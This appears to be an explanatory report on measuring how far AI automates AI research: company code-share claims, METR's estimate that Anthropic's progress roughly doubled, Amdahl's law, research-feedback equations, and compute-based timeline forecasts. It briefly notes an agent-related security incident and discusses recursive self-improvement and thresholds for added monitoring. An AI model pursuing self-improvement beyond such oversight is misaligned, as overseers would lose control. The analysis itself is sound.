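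| Metric | Sign of more automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI scores higher on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | The tasks are tidier than real research, mostly test software engineering, and may be in the training data |
| Comparisons of people, AI, and the two together | AI alone does best | Results depend on the people's skill and on the choice of tasks |
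| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger time savings | People misjudge their own speed and stop counting tasks they no longer do |
| Researchers' time | Hours shift from coding and analysis to directing and checking AI | Priorities change for other reasons, and software can't record thinking |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers do the same work | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
| Distribution of computing power | A larger share goes to agents working inside the company | Efficiency gains and customer demand also change the shares |
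| Capital's share of spending | Computing takes up more of the research budget | Larger training runs or dearer chips have the same effect |

A win by the mixed team shows that human checking still adds something if the person's role was to check the AI's work, but not if the person and the AI worked separately on different parts.

A company's research headcount can rise even as AI does more of the research. While some of the work still needs people, AI makes each of them more productive, so the company may want more of them until it no longer needs any. A growing research staff is therefore weak evidence against automation.

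Capital's share of research spending is a company's spending on computing for research divided by its total research spending. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget just to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86%, although AI does no more of the research. Data on how the company uses its computing power would show the difference, because the percentage of computing power going to internal AI agents would fall.

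An outsider who sees only a change in how researchers spend their time could easily mistake it for an effect of automation. OpenAI, for example, reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. It attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers moving from other areas, and says the rise accelerated after a July security incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

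Surveys have the opposite problem, since researchers know what they are being asked about but may answer inaccurately. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers deserve some suspicion because the trade was hypothetical and because, in METR's earlier trial, programmers who felt faster with AI were actually slower.

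OpenAI also asked researchers whether they would prefer its newest internal model or the help of a mid-career human engineer combined with a 2024 model. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 chose the newest model. The question closely resembles the threshold for "High" self-improvement capability in OpenAI's safety framework. As Chan and colleagues quote it, a model meets that threshold if its impact equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. However, 28 people are a small sample, and the question measured their preferences rather than the model's impact.

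Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. They also point out that automating the last human activity, such as setting the direction of research, might transform the pace of progress but barely change the metrics, a gap that Amdahl's law helps to explain. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and although they have a commercial interest in exaggerating automation, fear of government intervention could lead them to understate it.

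### The companies' own figures

The best-known figures measure the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's June 2026 claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software.

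Neither percentage measures the share of research that AI does. If researchers used to spend a quarter of their time writing code (an invented figure) and AI took over 80% of that, it would have taken over at most 20% of their work. The true figure would be lower, because somebody has to instruct the AI and read what it produces. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

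Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring how much AI research AI systems do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. They may be poor judges of who led a piece of work, and outsiders can't inspect the work. Such errors would distort the 26% more than the rise, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout. So large a rise in six months is hard to explain by rating error alone, but it would be much better evidence if an outside organisation had rated a sample of the work.

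OpenAI announced a milestone rather than a percentage of research done by AI. On 6 September 2026 it said it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). By March 2028 the company aims to have an "automated AI researcher" that would set its own research questions.

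The data OpenAI published with the announcement don't cover tasks lasting several days, so the boldest part of the claim has no published support. The longest band covers tasks of four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes in that band needed at least one human intervention, which is consistent with the definition because it allows for human direction. By October, agents were completing 35% of tasks in that band on their own, up from 13% in March.

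OpenAI cautions that some of that improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 50%. If researchers learn from experience and start delegating three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 65% even though the agents are no better. The success rate can also understate the improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

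Use of the agents has grown faster than their success. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays, or eight-hour blocks of agent activity, for every workday of human labour. By October the figure was 11 times the level in May, at 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, or about eight per human workday assuming a five-day week. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that the August figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total includes time agents spend on dead ends.

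### Two projects for the agents

Company researchers usually delegate parts of a project to AI agents, but Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole project in what they call a *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as if reviewing for a conference.

Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because the alternatives have serious gaps. Tests that a program can grade leave out open-ended research. Blind peer review covers it, and AI-written papers have passed, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak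 paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The two papers in the trial were NeurIPS submissions. *Personas* concerned the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them. *TabPFN* looked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for graphics processors, and access to the open web. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

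Both authors rejected the results, scoring the Personas paper 2 and the TabPFN paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found its experimental choices bizarre and apparently made after the fact. The agent had hand-picked the character traits it studied, and its way of measuring them risked being circular. Viet Nguyen objected to the TabPFN paper's logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no internal signal would work, which he called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing nearly impenetrable.

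The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, so engineering was not the problem. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses even resembled the authors'.

The judgement in between went wrong. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data, dropped it, and ended up with something weaker. More than half of the budget for model use was left at the end. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers weren't good enough, often for the reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments.

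The AI reviewers spotted these faults, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. If AI reviewers prove reliable, developers could use them to train AI systems to do better research.

The sample is tiny, and the reviewers, who had spent months on their own approaches, knew that an AI had written the papers. That could have biased them enough to reject a borderline paper, but these papers were far from borderline. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first harness is an unlikely explanation. More capable models have appeared since. A more basic uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended. If most of it is improving a well-defined score, agents could automate a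 great deal of it without the judgement these two lacked.

New unpublished papers keep appearing, so researchers can repeat the test on each generation of models. If the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, people who think AI is good only at engineering would struggle to explain it.

### Task lengths at work and on benchmarks

In November 2026, Naam used the companies' data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark trends badly misrepresent how well AI does research. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and tool failures. The corresponding horizons based on benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

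The nine-hour and six-hour figures are estimates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements. They rely on a rule of thumb that METR's time horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with that older model, the gap at OpenAI is still large, at a factor of 15.

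Part of the gap probably comes from differences in whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to a task, and in its experiment on its own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the code, the same ratio would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for a ratio of up to ten but replies that the gaps are much bigger. He also credits METR and *AI 2027* with recognising that real work might lag behind benchmarks.

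Defenders of the benchmark trend usually argue that exponential growth makes up such differences quickly, and Naam accepts the arithmetic. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. His case therefore depends on real horizons also growing more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

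OpenAI's published rates only partly support him. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so at those success rates the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. The table below gives rough estimates of the horizons, made by fitting METR's formula to the two success rates for each month and treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

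| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands, so its close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Any change in what researchers delegated would affect both rows. Still, the calculation suggests that each side can find support in the same data because growth inside OpenAI is only a little slower than on METR's tasks at 50% success but very slow at 80%.

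One possible explanation is that some failures have little to do with a task's length. If 10% of requests are impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Better models would then make rapid progress on long tasks while their 80% horizon stayed at a few minutes. The short horizon is what matters to a researcher who wants to delegate work without checking it, but the longer one may be more relevant to a laboratory that can run several attempts and easily recognise a good one.

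Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing there. The evidence for slow growth comes from one company over a few months and rests mainly on the higher success rate.

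## Whether AI's help speeds up AI progress

A company can hand much of its research to AI agents without its models improving much faster. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds something up, and people use the word for three different quantities:

- task uplift, for a single piece of work, such as fixing a bug
- researcher uplift, for everything one person produces
- progress uplift, for the rate at which models improve, at one company or across the field

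AI's help brings AGI sooner only if it speeds up AI progress itself (progress uplift). This is the hardest of the three kinds of uplift to measure, and most published figures are for the other two.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

The simple version of Amdahl's law assumes that AI does its share of the work almost instantly. If that share still takes some time, the formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*)

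Here *f* is the fraction of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster that part goes. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of it ten times as fast. Then *f* is 0.32 (0.40 × 0.80) and *s* is 10. AI's part shrinks from 32% of the original time to 3.2%, while the other 68% takes as long as before. The whole job takes 71.2% of the original time, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast.

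In this example, an AI that does its tasks ten times as fast as a person (a task uplift of 10) makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast overall (a researcher uplift of 1.4). Making the AI a hundred times as fast as a person would raise the researcher uplift only to 1.46. Keeping it ten times as fast but having it help with 80% of the researcher's work would raise the researcher uplift to 3.6.

Progress uplift can be even smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work and experiments have to wait for computing power. If, as a made-up example, the pace of progress were proportional to the square root of research labour, a researcher uplift of 1.4 for everyone would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.18.

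The amount of code people write is a poor guide to whether AI's help speeds up AI progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what such a rise implies about how much more productive AI makes researchers. The answer depends on whether research needs code and other work in fixed proportions.

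If it does, and researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, their code output could at most double, however fast coding became, because the other work would fill all their time. For output to rise eightfold, coding must have taken at least seven-eighths of their time before, which seems too high for research. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or the extra code adds less to research than the old code did. The first explanation implies a large researcher uplift and the second a small one. Kwa cautions that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions.

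Anthropic also asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster, and the speedup they achieve has grown from about 3 times to about 52 times. This figure covers only one program, which evidently had room for a 52-fold improvement. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains frontier models, leaving less room for improvement there. Even a large speedup in that code would not make the rest of the research faster.

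### The feedback condition

Whether the loop that Amodei describes, in which AI helps to build better AI, gathers pace or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe growth through research with an equation of this kind:

pace = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power
- the pace is the proportional growth rate of *A*, for example in doublings per year
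- *R* is research effort, from people and AI together
- λ (lambda) is the return to effort, so doubling *R* multiplies the pace by 2^λ
- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of *A* divides the pace by 2^β
- *c* is a constant that sets the units

The simplest assumption about the loop is that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* makes the pace proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

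If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, each doubling of *A* raises the pace by about 15%, so the next doubling comes sooner. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling lowers the pace by about 7%. In both cases AI makes progress faster than it would be with people alone, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first.

A large speed-up can also occur when the condition fails. If a new coding agent suddenly triples research effort and λ is 0.4, the pace of progress jumps by a factor of 1.55. It then falls gradually as ideas get harder to find, unless effort keeps growing. An observer who saw only the jump couldn't tell whether the condition held.

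The main dispute is over computing power for experiments. AI can multiply the number of researchers, but it can't multiply the chips they use to test their ideas as quickly. If labour and computing power contribute equally to research effort, and computing power is fixed, the exponent on labour halves from 0.7 to 0.35. That is less than the β of 0.5, so a loop that would have accelerated now slows down. In the extreme case, where every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power and all the chips are busy, extra researchers add nothing.

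Some people doubt that a limited supply of chips would stop AI from speeding up its own progress, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts, and learn more from small models. This argument is weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only in large models, because small experiments can't test them.

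Accounts that Anthropic staff gave METR suggest that labour has recently been a real constraint at the company. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one researcher recalled colleagues leaving some ideas untested because each took a day or two to code. With AI, they try far more ideas. But Brinsa points out that experiments that are quicker to set up can still wait for a training run.

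METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no sign that any would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding changed several times during the investigation. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. The finding applies to a company whose supply of computing power is growing, so it can't show whether the loop of AI speeding up AI progress would continue if that growth stopped. People who expect a bottleneck doubt that it would.

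### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy, but such answers have been badly wrong before. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, and outside experts forecast a cut of 38% to 39%, according to METR's summary. With the tools, the programmers took 19% longer, yet afterwards they still thought the tools had made them faster.

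The slowdown is out of date, because models can now complete far longer tasks. The programmers' mistaken beliefs are still relevant, because companies continue to rely on staff surveys. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also said the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

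By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

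Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, AI could be speeding up progress only modestly. If staff were thinking mainly of the work they now do with AI, and that work originally took 45% of their time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.7 times.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI, but they did not try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

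Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

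The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. An assumption that stretched only the top of the scale would make recent progress look faster.

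METR is confident that Anthropic did not get the acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2).

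The timing is some evidence that AI's help caused the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence than it first appears. One interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

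Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

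That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the assessment "is missing too much", and notes that critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently, and Rodriguez considers his reading the strongest objection to METR's conclusion. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. If the line fitted to the scores allows for a jump at Mythos, progress on either side of the jump is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

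This would change the conclusion about AI considerably. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.08 and the progress uplift about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by thezvi, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, so on Ord's reading the public data would be close to what a relatively cautious forecaster predicted. The data were a surprise on METR's reading, and Greenblatt called the study a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

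Models that came after Mythos can help show whether it was a one-time jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress, because after a one-time jump the trend should be no steeper than before. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Brinsa says only that the new models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. This more cautious view seems better supported, because three models over a few months are a short series.

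Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR does report that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris may be right, but readers can't see the redacted documents, so they would have to trust METR's reading of them to accept his reply.

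A different objection concerns what the speed-up is relative to. When METR included models from all developers, it got a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.9. This is a separate calculation from Ord's, and the match is a coincidence. METR offers two explanations:

- Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its progress look smaller by comparison.

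If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its acceleration is weak evidence about the field. A company can improve quickly by adopting methods that others already use, but the field as a whole can't. AGI depends on the best systems anywhere, so the figure for all developers is more relevant, even though the evidence about its causes comes from only one company. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced it was right.

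All these estimates rest on tasks that are easy to grade. METR acknowledges that this may exaggerate how much real work has sped up. It also sees a risk of the opposite error, since the index has sometimes understated practical gains. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores haven't accelerated much although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

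### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic had published lower figures than METR's only weeks before. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The later estimates moved closer to two:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026, public version | Less than 2 |
| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
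| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's estimate from benchmark scores, November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The 1.5 for Opus 5.5 is a minimum, so it is compatible with a doubling. The August description, "less than 2", is accurate for 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two.

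Such small differences attracted attention because Anthropic has a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

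METR's central estimate of two exactly meets the threshold if the threshold covers the total speed-up, but if it covers only the part that AI causes, the same estimate implies about 1.7, which falls short. With a range of 1.3 to 3, a measurement of this quality can't show whether the company is above or below two. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. That would be a change in the company's position, but not an independent measurement of its speed.

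### Evidence that the loop sustains itself

A doubling of the pace doesn't show whether λ is greater or smaller than β, because it may come from a single large increase in research effort. If, after the doubling, each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did, while computing power and staff grow no faster than before, the returns to effort are probably outweighing the growing difficulty. If the pace settles at twice the old rate or falls back, AI is a valuable research tool but the loop isn't accelerating on its own.

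Rodriguez reports that METR sees signs that the speed-up may be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. These signs deserve close attention, but a few months of data aren't enough to distinguish a real increase from noise or from an effect of the order in which a company happens to finish its models.

A company could test the loop more directly by giving some research teams its newest model and others a year-old model, with equal computing power, and comparing how much each team improved training over several months. Repeating this with each generation of models would show whether progress uplift was growing. The company could then check whether it was growing fast enough to offset any increase in the effort needed for each further gain. The experiment would deliberately slow some teams down, and discoveries that spread between teams would make the comparison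 less reliable.

It also matters whether AI assists researchers or contributes independently. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, though there are signs that its independent contributions will soon play a larger part. As long as people must supply the most important ideas, their number and working hours limit the loop. If a company's progress kept accelerating with the same number of researchers, or continued at full speed when many of them moved to other work, that would be much stronger evidence than another productivity poll.

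Outsiders would currently struggle to see any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the transparency laws some governments have recently passed don't focus on this kind of progress.

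## Growth in computing power and investment

Computing power, or compute, is one of the few indicators of AGI that doesn't rest mainly on AI developers' own accounts. Outsiders can count the chips that manufacturers sell and read what technology companies report spending on data centres. Forecasters have focused most on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

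### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers rarely publish the number, but Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to work it out. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, the total is:

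100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The other method starts from the model's size and the amount of text it trained on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how the parameter should change. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, had about 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which matches Epoch AI's figure.

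### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its *loss* measures how wrong its predictions are on average. Loss falls with compute along a curve of this kind:

loss = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute would remove (because text is partly unpredictable), and *k* and *b* are constants estimated from data. If *b* is 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the error above *E*, and halving that part of the error takes about a million times as much compute. These returns are poor, but they follow a regular curve, so a developer can fit it to small training runs and predict the error of a large one before paying for it.

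Predicting a model's loss isn't the same as predicting its abilities, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning. If the model's loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 1, its average loss would fall by only 0.0002. A developer could forecast the average almost perfectly and still not know that the model was about to acquire this ability. No point on the loss curve corresponds to AGI, either.

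### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute takes account of this by multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold:

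5 × 3 = 15

The growth in training compute is fairly well established, but the rate of algorithmic progress is not. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* collects several estimates of how long it takes for better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a fixed result. The table combines each estimate with fivefold growth in training compute.

| Basis of the estimate | Halving time | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over five years |
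|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six areas of computing, slow end | 36 months | 1.3 times | 6.3 times | 10,000 times |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times | 8.4 times | 42,000 times |
| Six areas of computing, fast end | 13 months | 1.9 times | 9.5 times | 77,000 times |
| Epoch AI's figure for recent AI | About 8 months | 3 times | 15 times | 760,000 times |

After five years, the highest estimate of algorithmic progress is more than 70 times the lowest. The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tasks. Algorithms improve slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, and up to ten times faster on hard ones. So no single multiplier can be right for every ability AGI would need.

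### Cotra's countdown

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used effective compute to forecast transformative AI in a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She defined a transformative model as one whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. She asked how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford it.

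Nobody knew the amount, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six guesses, or "biological anchors", from it. Epoch AI lists her median for each and the weight she gave it:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
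| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low. "Horizon" here means how much experience a model needs during training to show whether a change made it better or worse. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, since models can already do tasks of that length without being AGI. But METR measures the length of tasks that models complete, which is only indirect evidence of how long feedback takes during training.

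Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. These assumptions gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. She rounded the median to 2050.

Cotra's forecast turned out to depend more on the speed of growth than on the choice of anchor. The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, but exponential growth covers such distances quickly, and Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's assumption for effective compute at 3.6-fold growth a year, a rate that would take 23 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. The rate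 based on Epoch AI's data is 10.7-fold, which would take less than 13 years. Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year, not 200%. She had relied mainly on the study of image recognition, and had written that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

Other critics doubted that brains could provide any threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, distrusted the anchors and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the report on his blog Cold Takes, conceded that it "acts as if" developers would build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, though they almost certainly won't.

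The lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, can now be checked roughly, but disagreement over whether it has been passed makes the anchors hard to use as an indicator. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, this would equal 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, or 12 times the lifetime anchor. The anchor would then be too low, because Grok 4 did not have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. If algorithms had improved by only 30% a year, the equivalent would be 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the anchor would still be untested.

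In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she had set a less demanding threshold, reasoning that AI that automated most AI research might be enough to set off the larger transformation. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked ten forecasts she had made in January, all about tasks rather than compute, and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, but no AI system was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

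Some forecasters still use a compute threshold but no longer derive it from the brain. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) sets the threshold using measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue it earns, and how long its time horizon is. This is an improvement because new data can correct each of these measurements, whereas no new model can show how much computation evolution performed.

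### Computing power in late 2026

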